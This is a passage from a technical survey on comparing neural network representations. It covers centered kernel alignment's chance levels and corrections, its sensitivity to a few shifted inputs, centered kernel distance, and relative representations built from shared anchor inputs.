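The participation ratio equals $d$ when all components have the same variance and is close to 1 when a single component dominates. A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of only 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. The formula with $d$ in it therefore gives a worst case, but the chance level also rises with width in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths within two model families, using the same 1,024 images. The score a pair had to exceed to count as better than chance rose with the pair's combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

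Layers that do share something are also affected. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed and the width grows, the score of two partly similar Gaussian layers goes to 1, however weak the true similarity is. For layers of this kind with a chance level $b$ and a true CKA of $c$, the score is about

$$b + (1-b)\,c$$

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, a pair of representations with a true CKA of 0.25 gets a score of 0.85, and a pair with no similarity gets 0.80. Someone who saw those scores would probably call both pairs very similar.

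### Debiased CKA

Since the trouble comes from comparing inputs with themselves, the remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Song and colleagues had worked out how to do this for HSIC, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted their estimator in an updated version of the paper on CKA. Set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1\right]$$

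The first term sums the agreement over pairs of distinct inputs. The other two terms handle centering without reintroducing self-comparisons. Debiased CKA replaces each of the three HSIC terms in the usual formula with this quantity. It needs at least four inputs. Its values for unrelated layers scatter around zero, so they are sometimes slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing image networks with brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. They compared the layers of two convolutional networks with fMRI recordings from three people for 720 images and MEG recordings from three people for 1,854 images. In one control, they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the brain's response to another image. In a second, they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

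Ordinary CKA failed both controls. It gave the random numbers high scores, and correctly paired data scored no higher than shuffled data for MEG and only slightly higher for fMRI. The scores also increased through the layers of both networks whether or not the pairing was correct, so a researcher without the shuffled control could have reported a trend that had nothing to do with the images. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and slightly positive for the correctly paired fMRI data. It also recovered the pattern found in earlier studies, where early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers.

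Murphy and colleagues were puzzled that ordinary CKA gave different results for shuffled recordings and random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and spread as the recordings at each location. They suggest that the measure responds to a general pattern in brain data, but the participation ratio offers a simpler explanation. Activity at different locations in the brain tends to rise and fall together, which lowers the participation ratio and therefore the chance level. Random numbers drawn separately for each location lack those correlations.

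### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest score expected by chance tends to rise with the number of pairs, so deeper networks can look more alike even when they are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues prove that this excess is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs of layers whose chance scores have a spread of $\sigma$. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would lie about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 about 4 standard deviations above it. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons in a real network is smaller than $M$.

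For very wide layers this effect is small. With 1,024 inputs and 8,192 independent units per layer, the chance level is 0.89, but the standard deviation is only about 0.0002, so even a search over 16,384 pairs adds less than 0.001. The search probably distorts results more in real networks, because their layers have different chance levels. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 20 score 0.02, while two with a ratio of 400 score 0.28, so a search for the best match will tend to pick the second pair. Deeper networks give the search more pairs to choose from, and they are usually wider as well.

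### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing CKA doesn't correct for the search, and it works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues handle both problems by extending the shuffling described in the first section. For a single pair of layers, their procedure works as follows.

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
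3. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated layers exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. If the real score $s$ is above the threshold, report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. Otherwise report 0.
5. Report a p-value as well, which is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one.

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. In the example with 4,096 units, a score of 0.85 and a threshold of about 0.80 give a calibrated score of 0.25, which is the true similarity. The two match for simple Gaussian layers because step 4 solves the formula $b + (1-b)c$ for $c$. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA and debiased CKA agreed closely in their simulations.

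When researchers report the highest score among many layer pairs, they must repeat the search for that maximum each time they shuffle the inputs. In each repetition, they apply one new random order to all layers of the second network, compute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. They set the threshold from 200 such maxima. Using the same order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighboring layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best is not enough, because each unrelated pair has up to a 5% chance of passing its own threshold. If that chance is 5%, at least one of 144 independent pairs would pass about 99.9% of the time.

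The procedure takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling only rearranges the existing Gram matrix. Running 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. The procedure also works for any other measure with a known maximum, such as mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN), the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that two representations have in common. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, and doesn't depend on the width.

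Gröger and colleagues first tested the calibration on pairs of independently drawn matrices, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. Raw CKA increased with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero and gave false alarms no more than 5% of the time. The results were similar for distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian. They then added a common signal to both matrices, with increasing amounts of noise. Raw scores remained at about 0.4 to 0.6 even when the signal was undetectable, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. With a strong signal, both kinds of score showed the same pattern, so the correction did not hide real agreement.

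To test the correction for the search, they simulated pairs of unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many units as inputs. The best raw score increased with the number of layers. The best score still increased when each pair of layers was calibrated separately, but not when the search was calibrated as a whole.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret because two untrained random networks can be related if they receive the same inputs. They treated such networks as unrelated and found that raw CKA increased with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But a wide layer of random linear units roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two such layers both resemble the input and therefore each other. If the inputs have $D$ independent dimensions and each layer has $d$ random linear units, their CKA with unlimited inputs is about $d/(D+d)$, or 0.5 when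 $D$ equals $d$. Calibrated scores can be close to zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have units.

Shuffling tests whether the pairing of inputs affects the score, and two untrained networks can pass that test. A positive calibrated score is therefore evidence of a relationship between two networks, but that relationship may come from the input. Only a comparison with untrained networks of the same architecture can show how much of the agreement comes from training.

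The statistical guarantee also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, since consecutive frames look alike, and shuffling them freely would make the chance level too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that either keep each group together or reorder inputs only within groups. Shuffling within groups could also help with the class-mean problem from the section on stitching. If two classifiers agree only about which images belong to the same class, shuffling images within each class will hardly change their score. If the score falls, the classifiers also agree about differences between images of the same class.

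### Moving a few points

Debiasing and calibration correct for accidental agreement, but they don't help when a small part of the data dominates the geometry. Davari, Horoi and colleagues studied this problem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023). Murphy and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that moving a subset of the points can change the score, and that targeted changes can raise or lower it without affecting what the network does.

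A calculation shows how little has to move. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, so that two inputs are typically about 14 apart. Suppose also that the next layer ignores one direction in this space, as it must if it has fewer than 100 units. Now move 1% of the inputs 50 units along that direction. The network's output stays exactly the same for every input, so any classes that the later layers could tell apart remain just as easy to tell apart. But the variance along the ignored direction rises from 1 to 25.75, and the CKA between the original layer and the altered one is

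$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99 + 25.75^2}} \approx 0.36$$

The same change can also create similarity. Take two layers of this kind that are completely unrelated, with a CKA of 0, and move the same 1% of inputs in both. The ignored directions of the two layers now have a covariance of 24.75, and the score becomes

$$\frac{24.75^2}{99 + 25.75^2} \approx 0.80$$

Both results assume unlimited inputs, so debiasing doesn't change them. Calibration doesn't remove the 0.80 either, because shuffling breaks the match between the inputs that moved. The calibrated score is right in the narrow sense that the two networks single out the same inputs, but it isn't evidence about the other 99%.

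Networks can end up in this state without tampering, as in the block structure that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced to a few images. Leaving out the most influential images and recomputing the score, as they did, is a sensible precaution for any comparison with CKA. Another is to use a measure based on neighbors, such as mKNN. Moving 1% of the inputs changes the neighbors of those inputs but leaves most other neighborhoods the same, so mKNN would barely change.

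Scores are easiest to manipulate when researchers train a network to obtain them, which is why Qian and Pehlevan avoided using CKA as a penalty. Training toward a high score had better results in a study by Dapello and colleagues, cited by Murphy and colleagues, which used CKA to make a network's activations more like those in the visual cortex of macaques. The resulting models also matched human behavior better and were harder to fool with altered images. Because the training rewarded high CKA, a higher score alone would not be evidence that the networks had learned something useful from the brain data, but these other gains are.

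### Which inputs and which units

A CKA score compares two networks only on the inputs used to compute it. Take again the network that sorts images by background color and the one that sorts them by digit, and suppose that each forms tight, equally spaced clusters. CKA is 1 on images where every digit has its own color, because both networks group those images identically. It is 0 when the colors are random, because the two groupings are then independent. Both scores are correct, even though the networks are the same in both cases. Adding more images of the first kind would never reveal the difference, so researchers have to choose inputs based on the question they want to answer.

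The sample of units matters too. A brain recording captures only a small fraction of the neurons in an area, and researchers sometimes reduce a large layer to fewer dimensions before analyzing it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the numbers of units in the samples, and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the participation ratios of the full populations, debiased CKA is approximately the true value divided by

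$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}$$

When 200 units are sampled from each of two populations with a participation ratio of 300, a perfect match scores about 0.40. Murphy and colleagues concluded from their random matrices that debiasing makes CKA independent of the number of units. Chun and colleagues point out that this is true only when the real similarity is zero, because then there is no similarity to underestimate.

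Their correction extends the original debiased estimator, which leaves out comparisons of an input with itself, by also leaving out comparisons of a unit with itself. These unit comparisons inflate the denominator of CKA, where each network is compared with itself.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. They split the electrodes in one brain area of one animal into two groups. Both groups sample the same population, so the true CKA between them is 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both far too low and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

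Between the two macaques, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for IT, a late area involved in recognizing objects. The best-matching layers of two convolutional networks were also less similar to IT than to V1, by a similar factor, so the networks matched all three areas about equally well relative to the agreement between animals. Without that comparison, the lower scores for IT could suggest that networks resemble the brain less in its later stages. Researchers therefore need an upper reference point for a score as well as a lower one. When they compare networks of different architectures, they can get an upper one by training one of the architectures twice from different random weights.

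An artificial layer needs no correction for missing units if all its units are available and the question is about that layer. When Gröger and colleagues tried Chun and colleagues' estimator on simulated layers with a shared signal, it stayed near its maximum, while debiased and calibrated CKA were much lower. A plausible explanation is that each unit had its own independent noise, which would average out in a much larger population with the same signal, making the two representations nearly identical. Debiased CKA compares the noisy layers themselves, while Chun and colleagues' estimator compares the larger populations their units might have come from.

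### A distance without bias

Even this estimator is slightly biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. This is partly because CKA divides one estimated quantity by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues found that the remaining bias from this division was much smaller than the bias from sampling units.

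The centered kernel distance (CKD) avoids the division. It uses the same three HSIC terms, with each Gram matrix divided by its number of units:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \text{HSIC}(K,K) + \text{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L)$$

Each term has an unbiased estimator, and a sum of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the result. For $M$ inputs and samples of $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units, let

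$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N_X} + \frac{1}{N_Y}$$

The variance is then at most a constant times $\text{CKD}^2 \cdot \epsilon + \epsilon^2$, so the estimate becomes more precise as the two representations become more alike.

This rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. Many statistical problems require exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows, but comparing two representations by CKD does not, which matters for inputs such as photographs that vary in many ways. In simulations with inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, the error stayed within the predicted rate. Trained convolutional networks gave similar results on ImageNet photographs and on an unfamiliar set of images.

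The bound also shows whether sampling more inputs or more units would help more. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units from each network, $\epsilon$ is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to about 0.020, while twice as many units would reduce it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise sampling about as many inputs as units, unless one is much harder to obtain than the other.

Because CKD removes the division, it depends on the scale of the activations. Two identical layers have a distance of 0. If one network's activations double, the squared distance becomes nine times $\text{HSIC}(K,K)$, although CKA would still be 1. For most questions about shared features, a change in scale shouldn't count as a difference. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't present CKD as a better measure than CKA. Their result is mainly about how much data a reliable comparison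 needs.

They also criticize calibration by shuffling because it corrects the zero point of a score but not the bias from observing only some of the inputs and units. In the example with 200 units, debiased CKA already has the right zero point, but a perfect match still scores 0.40.

### Losing information without losing the score

A measure with the right chance level can still overlook what matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's sensitivity criterion requires a score to fall when a representation loses something important. For CKA, a calculation shows how much a layer can lose first. Suppose a layer has 512 principal components whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Delete all but the first ten. Because CKA weights components by variance, its value for the original layer and what is left of it is

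$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 1/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{512} 1/i^2}} \approx 0.97$$

The layer has lost 98% of its directions and 57% of its variance. If a later layer relied on any of the 502 deleted components, the network could fail completely while CKA still showed a nearly perfect match. None of the corrections above would change this, because the score is accurate for what CKA measures.

Murphy and colleagues cite simulations by Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) that tested whether CKA can pick out the right model when one of the candidates is correct. Han and colleagues generated artificial brain data from known networks, and CKA identified the source network reasonably well, but only under unrealistically favorable conditions. This test is harder than finding the corresponding layer in a second copy of the same network, and closer to what researchers need when they compare different architectures.

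No measure was best in every domain of the *ReSi* benchmark, so CKA has no general ranking against the others. Xiong and colleagues agree with Klabunde and colleagues that researchers should ideally use several measures together. This helps most if the measures fail in different ways. For example, debiased and calibrated CKA would both miss the deleted components, but a linear regression predicting the original layer from the ten remaining components would explain only 43% of the layer's variance.

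## How relative representations compare networks through shared anchors

A relative representation describes an input by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors. Two networks may give a photograph different values for every coordinate, but its similarities to the same 300 anchor photographs, listed in the same order for each network, can be compared entry by entry. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), mainly to reuse parts of trained networks, and researchers now also use it to measure how similar networks are.

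The idea came from an observation about autoencoders, which squeeze an input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Moschella and colleagues trained the same autoencoder several times on handwritten digits, with only two units in the narrow layer. The resulting clouds of points looked roughly like rotated copies of one another. The method assumes that, more generally, randomness in training changes a representation only in ways that preserve angles.

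### The calculation

Choose $m$ anchor inputs $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and encode them with the network $E$. The relative representation of an input $x$ is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(E(x), E(a_1)), \dots, \cos(E(x), E(a_m))\big)$$

where the cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The second network does the same with its own encodings of the same anchors.

Suppose a two-unit layer places an input at (1, 1) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input lies at 45 degrees to both anchors, so its relative representation is (0.71, 0.71). The table shows what happens when the whole layer, including the anchors, changes.

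| Change to the layer | Relative representation of the input |
|---|---|
| None | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) |
| First axis stretched by 3 | (0.95, 0.32) |
| 1,000 noise columns added | both about 0, give or take 0.03 |
| Every point shifted by (10, 10) | both above 0.99 |

Only the rotation leaves the result unchanged. The stretch moves the input to (3, 1), which is much closer in angle to the first anchor. The noise makes all the vectors nearly perpendicular to one another, and the shift makes them all point in the same direction.

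If every input serves as an anchor, the relative representations form an $n$ by $n$ table of the cosines between all pairs of inputs. This is the Gram matrix of the activations after each row has been scaled to length 1. With 300 anchors and 1,000 inputs, the method uses 300 of the table's 1,000 columns. Relative representations therefore rely on similarities between pairs of inputs, as CKA does, and neither is affected by rotation or uniform scaling. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity ignores the length of each individual vector, but it is affected by adding the same vector to every activation, a shift that CKA removes by centering.

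Researchers often compare two networks' relative representations by taking the cosine between each input's two lists of anchor similarities and averaging over inputs. This score has no fixed chance level. If all the activations in each of two unrelated networks point in roughly the same direction, so that every entry in the lists is close to 0.9 and varies by about 0.03, the average is above 0.99. The score therefore needs a shuffled baseline as much as CKA does.

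### Joining networks without a trained stitch

A shared format also lets researchers join two networks without training a stitching layer. Moschella and colleagues trained a decoder, such as a classifier, on one encoder's relative representations, then gave it another encoder's relative representations with no further training. The decoder was trained on similarities to anchors from the start, unlike the second half of an ordinary network. Training networks this way lowered performance only slightly. The largest drop among seven datasets was on CIFAR-100, where they had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 66.7 out of 100, compared with 68.9 for ordinary networks.

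The first experiment combined encoders and decoders from autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With relative representations, the reconstruction error averaged over four image datasets was 2.8 when a decoder worked with its own encoder and 8.2 when it worked with another autoencoder's. For ordinary autoencoders, the corresponding errors were 1.6 and about 100.

Text classifiers were a harder test. In one set of experiments, Moschella and colleagues joined four pretrained transformers (ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT). In another, they trained a classifier on English product reviews and tested it on reviews in other languages, each encoded by a transformer pretrained on that language. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F1 scores.

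| Task | Decoder with its own encoder | Joined through anchors | Joined directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Topic of encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Reviews, two classes, across architectures | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Reviews, star ratings, across architectures | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |
| English classifier, Spanish reviews | 90.1 | 82.8 | 43.7 |
| English classifier, French reviews | 90.1 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
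| English classifier, Japanese reviews | 90.1 | 65.7 | 48.7 |

Guessing scores about 50 on the two-class tasks. The Spanish encoder kept about four fifths of the English encoder's advantage over guessing, and the Japanese encoder kept about two fifths. The encoders had never trained on the English classifier's labels, so this is good evidence that models of different languages represent positive and negative reviews in related, though far from identical, ways.

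The last column is a weak baseline, since nobody would expect two sets of arbitrary coordinates to match. A linear map fitted to the same anchors would be a much stronger one. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lähner and Moeller (2024) showing that simple linear transformations can rival anchor-based methods.

For images, Moschella and colleagues joined encoders and decoders from different networks, using three vision transformers and a convolutional network called RexNet. When the task was to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, the joined transformers scored 78 to 85, compared with 89 to 92 for decoders with their own encoders. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the joined scores fell to 45 to 62, compared with 76 to 82 for decoders with their own encoders. The networks' representations are evidently much less similar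 for fine distinctions than for broad groups.

### What a successful join shows

No part of the join learns from the sender's activations, so it can't learn an arbitrary translation. This is an advantage over a trained stitch like Smith and colleagues' stitching layer, which learned such a translation when they shifted every digit label by one.

But the anchors themselves provide a translation. In the earlier example of the color network and the digit network, every digit has its own color, and both networks form tight, equally spaced clusters centered on the origin. With one image from each class as an anchor, a 0 on red gets the relative representation (1, −0.5, −0.5) from both networks. Its representation matches the same anchor's in both, in the color network because both images are red and in the digit network because both show a 0. A classifier trained on one network's relative representations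 would therefore work perfectly on the other's. Even clusters of random noise, one per class, would produce matching relative representations if they were equally spaced.

Real networks show a milder form of this problem. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with 300 random anchors in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. Joining a small and a base-sized vision transformer gave F1 scores of 75 and 82 in the two directions. But when they tested whether an image's relative representation in one transformer could be used to find the same image in the other, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.016. (This score is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) The two models' relative representations matched well enough to sort images into 20 groups, but hardly matched at all for individual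 images, at least as this method measures it.

Retrieval is therefore the more demanding test, but relative representations sometimes pass it. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text, using 300 anchors and about 20,000 shared words. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, so a word's nearest match was usually the same word in the other set. The wider neighborhoods agreed less, with overlap scores of 0.34 and 0.39, which correspond to sharing roughly five or six of the ten nearest neighbors.

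They also trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of a citation graph, and compared each with one accurate reference network. During training, a network's accuracy and its similarity to the reference rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.955 among networks that reached 50% accuracy. This fits the Anna Karenina scenario, in which accurate networks learn similar representations. But the reference network had learned the same labels, so the similarity may mostly reflect how well each network separated the classes.

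### Known correspondences

The method requires each anchor in one network to be matched with an anchor in the other. This is trivial when both networks process the same images, because the same images can serve as anchors for both. For two languages, or for images and text, someone has to supply matched pairs. When Moschella and colleagues replaced the translated reviews with parallel sentences from Wikipedia as anchors, the French score fell from 78.5 to 70.4, while the Japanese score hardly changed.

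Maiorca and Moschella, the two lead authors, later wrote doctoral theses that center on correspondence between networks. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that knowing which elements refer to the same content is what reveals the geometry two networks share. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) describes an extension that starts from a handful of known anchor pairs and estimates more by optimization. The method then needs fewer known pairs, but estimating the rest assumes that the two spaces have similar shapes, so agreement on the estimated pairs alone is not evidence of similarity.

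### More than rotation and scale

The stretch in the worked example can make networks with exactly the same information look different. Svendsen and colleagues showed this by training autoencoders to have representations stretched into long, thin clouds. When they joined the networks using random anchors and cosine similarity, the resulting digits were unrecognizable, although each intact autoencoder worked well.

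One proposed fix is to use several similarity functions at once. Cannistraci and colleagues (2024) compute a relative representation for each function and combine them, because one usually can't tell in advance which kind of change separates two networks. This is sensible when the goal is to join networks in practice. But it has the same drawback as a test of similarity as searching many pairs of layers for the best match, because each additional function is another chance to find agreement by accident.

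Inverse relative projection, also in Maiorca's thesis, converts relative representations back into a network's own coordinates, so that a decoder never trained on anchors can use them. The receiving network's anchors, scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix $A$. An activation $x$ of length 1 has the relative representation $r = Ax$, and solving this equation recovers $x$ if there are at least as many independent anchors as units. Solving it with the sending network's $r$ instead gives the point in the receiver's space that best fits those similarities. Apart from the scaling of lengths, the operation is a linear map determined by the anchors alone. It acts as a stitching layer without training on the task, but it still relies on the angles being the same in both networks.

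Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replace the angle between an input's activation and an anchor's with a distance based on changes in the decoder's output. They divide the straight line between the two activations into short steps, pass each point through the decoder and add up how much the output changes. Differences along a direction that the decoder ignores add nothing to the distance, however large they are. The exact distance follows the shortest path, which may be curved, but on two simple autoencoders the straight-line version ranked pairs of images in almost the same order.

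This distance gave nearly perfect retrieval from few anchors when the autoencoders differed in their random starting weights. Five anchors were enough to match images across two networks, and a linear map fitted to those matches gave nearly perfect reconstructions.

That result follows in large part from how the distance is measured. With a single step, the distance is the pixel difference between two reconstructed images. Any two autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly would produce the same images and so agree exactly, whatever their internal codes looked like. Using more steps also takes into account the space between the two points, but much of the agreement still comes from the endpoints. The method is a good way to find corresponding points, but weaker evidence that the codes themselves are organized alike.

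Classifiers and self-supervised models don't reconstruct anything, so Yu and colleagues trained an extra output head on each. They compared a residual network, two vision transformers and DINOv2, training each head either to predict classes or to tell individual images apart. The table shows results for two of their five datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of bird photographs.

| Distance | Retrieval, CIFAR-10 | Retrieval, birds | Joined accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Joined accuracy, birds |
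|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.13 | 0.14 | 91% | 53% |
| Through a class head | 0.05 | 0.28 | 96% | 60% |
| Through an image head | 0.39 | 0.52 | 92% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, the class head gave the best joined accuracy and the worst retrieval. Distances measured through class predictions are very small between two pictures of the same kind of animal, which helps with classification but makes individual pictures hard to find. (The accuracies include each model joined to itself. Without those cases, the figures for the class head and for cosine on birds are 54% and 47%.) The image head greatly improved retrieval on every dataset, but its comparison covers several newly trained layers as well as each model.

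### The number and placement of anchors

With a single anchor, each input is represented by one number, and duplicating that anchor adds no information. More generally, the relative representation can't have more independent dimensions than there are independent anchors. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors when the encoders were frozen. When the encoder and decoder were trained together, adding anchors sometimes made training unstable.

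The method of choosing anchors made only a small difference. Picking inputs far apart from one another gave the best neighbor scores, and picking inputs near the centers of clusters gave the best average cosine, but picking them at random came close on both measures.

They also attributed RexNet's poor results to too few anchors. A decoder trained on RexNet scored only 53 to 60 with the transformers' representations, while RexNet's own representations scored 75 to 80 with the transformers' decoders. RexNet was the only one of the four encoders with more units than there were anchors. Svendsen and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation when they repeated the experiment with 300 anchors, fewer than the units in any of the encoders, and got the opposite asymmetry. RexNet's representations scored 53 to 57 with the transformers' decoders, while the other direction reached 71 to 78. The two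 tables look almost like mirror images, so one may have its labels reversed. Either way, the direction of the difference isn't a safe basis for conclusions about architecture.

### Length and centering

Cosine similarity ignores length, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) have the same relative representation. Networks may store information in a vector's length, such as confidence about a feature, and a relative representation discards it. Short vectors are also a problem because small disturbances change their direction a lot. In the worked example, adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of (1, 1) changes its representation from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.74, 0.67). The same disturbance to (0.1, 0.1) changes its representation from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45).

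Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that shifting activations changes their cosine similarity, but expect normalization inside the networks to keep activations roughly centered. They often aren't centered in transformers, where activations tend to lie in a narrow cone away from the origin. An easy remedy is to subtract each network's mean activation before computing the similarities.

Svendsen and colleagues go further and replace cosine similarity with a whitened inner product. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the units, the similarity between an input $x$ and an anchor $a$ is

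$$(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

Subtracting the mean removes shifts, and dividing by the covariance removes stretches. In the worked example, if both units start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the input (1, 1) has similarities (1, 1). After the stretch, the first similarity is 3 times 3 divided by the new variance of 9, which is again 1. The same holds for any invertible linear map, and length still counts. (In practice they adjust $\Sigma$ slightly to make the inverse stable, so the invariance is only approximate.)

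An anchor can also be a weighted average of many inputs instead of a single input. The weights are learned in training, but each anchor uses the same inputs and weights in every network. Averaging makes an anchor less sensitive to how one network represents any single input.

The two changes together greatly improved matching between language models. Svendsen and colleagues took TinyLlama, a small Gemma model and two sizes of GPT-2, and tested whether a sentence's representation in one model retrieved the same sentence in another. Retrieval succeeded 0.3% to 9.9% of the time with random anchors and cosine similarity, and 82% to 96% of the time with learned anchors and whitening, on models not used to train the anchors. Someone relying on the original method would have wrongly concluded that these models have almost nothing in common.

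But whitening has a drawback that Kornblith and colleagues' theorem predicts. With every input as an anchor and no adjustment to $\Sigma$, the table of whitened similarities depends only on which patterns across the inputs a layer can express linearly, and not on how strongly it expresses them. CCA compares the same thing, so whitened relative representations ignore stretching, as CCA does and CKA does not. Like CCA, they also cannot tell layers apart when the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs. Svendsen and colleagues used 3,300 sentences, all generated from templates, for layers of up to 2,048 units. Repeating the experiment with more varied text and a shuffled control would make the result much more convincing.

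In the experiments, neither whitening nor learning the anchors was enough alone. Whitening with random anchors often gave lower accuracy than cosine similarity did, and learned anchors with cosine similarity performed about as well as random ones.

### When trained anchors create the agreement

If the anchors are trained, a high score may come from that training rather than from similarity between the networks. How serious this problem is depends on how training is allowed to change the anchors.

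Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *ReLATE*, place almost no constraints on the anchors. They connect a frozen image model, DINOv2, to a frozen language model, RoBERTa, through 512 anchors in each. The anchors start as random vectors rather than inputs, unrelated across the two models, and training on about 83,000 captioned photographs adjusts them so that a photograph and its caption have similar relative representations. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also used 512 captioned photographs as fixed anchors. The table shows how often the correct caption or photograph ranked first, averaged over both directions and two datasets, when all parts of an image or caption count equally.

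| Anchors | Retrieval |
|---|---|
| 512 fixed pairs | 3.9% |
| All 83,000 pairs, fixed | 17.1% |
| 512 trained anchors | 48.3% |

Once an activation is scaled to length 1, its cosines with a fixed list of anchors are a linear function of it. Training 512 free anchors in a 1,024-dimensional space therefore means training a 512-by-1,024 matrix whose only constraint is that its rows have length 1. With trained anchors, relative representations are a pair of trained linear maps into a common space, much like a stitching layer.

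A linear map can fit almost anything when there are no more training pairs than dimensions, so agreement between such maps on the training pairs can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues tested on new photographs and captions, so the 48.3% shows that the two models contain related information that linear maps can extract, but not that the models already agreed about which inputs are similar. The comparison using fixed anchors tested that directly and showed little agreement.

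Svendsen and colleagues' anchors have much less freedom, because each anchor must be the same mixture of the same inputs in every network, and the network under test has no part in choosing the mixture. They also trained a version that never compared networks and only spread the anchors evenly within each space. This version raised the mean reciprocal rank for matching images between the small and base-sized transformers from 0.016 to 0.28. Training the anchors to agree across networks raised it further, to 0.40. So most of the improvement can't come from rewarding agreement. The further gain may come from choosing mixtures on which the networks happen to agree, which would leave their disagreements out of the score.

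### Forecasting networks of several architectures

Most of the networks in these experiments were transformers. Kucukahmetler and colleagues compared a wider range of designs: multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers), recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward), transformers and echo-state networks. An echo-state network is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay random, and only its linear output layer is fitted to the data. They trained the networks to forecast seven simulated systems, including a double pendulum and the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables.

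For each network, they standardized every unit, which also centers it, and computed relative representations from 80 anchors. They did the same for the observed trajectories, which they call the true system. The table shows forecasting error and average cosine similarity to the true system for the basic version of each design on the Lorenz system.

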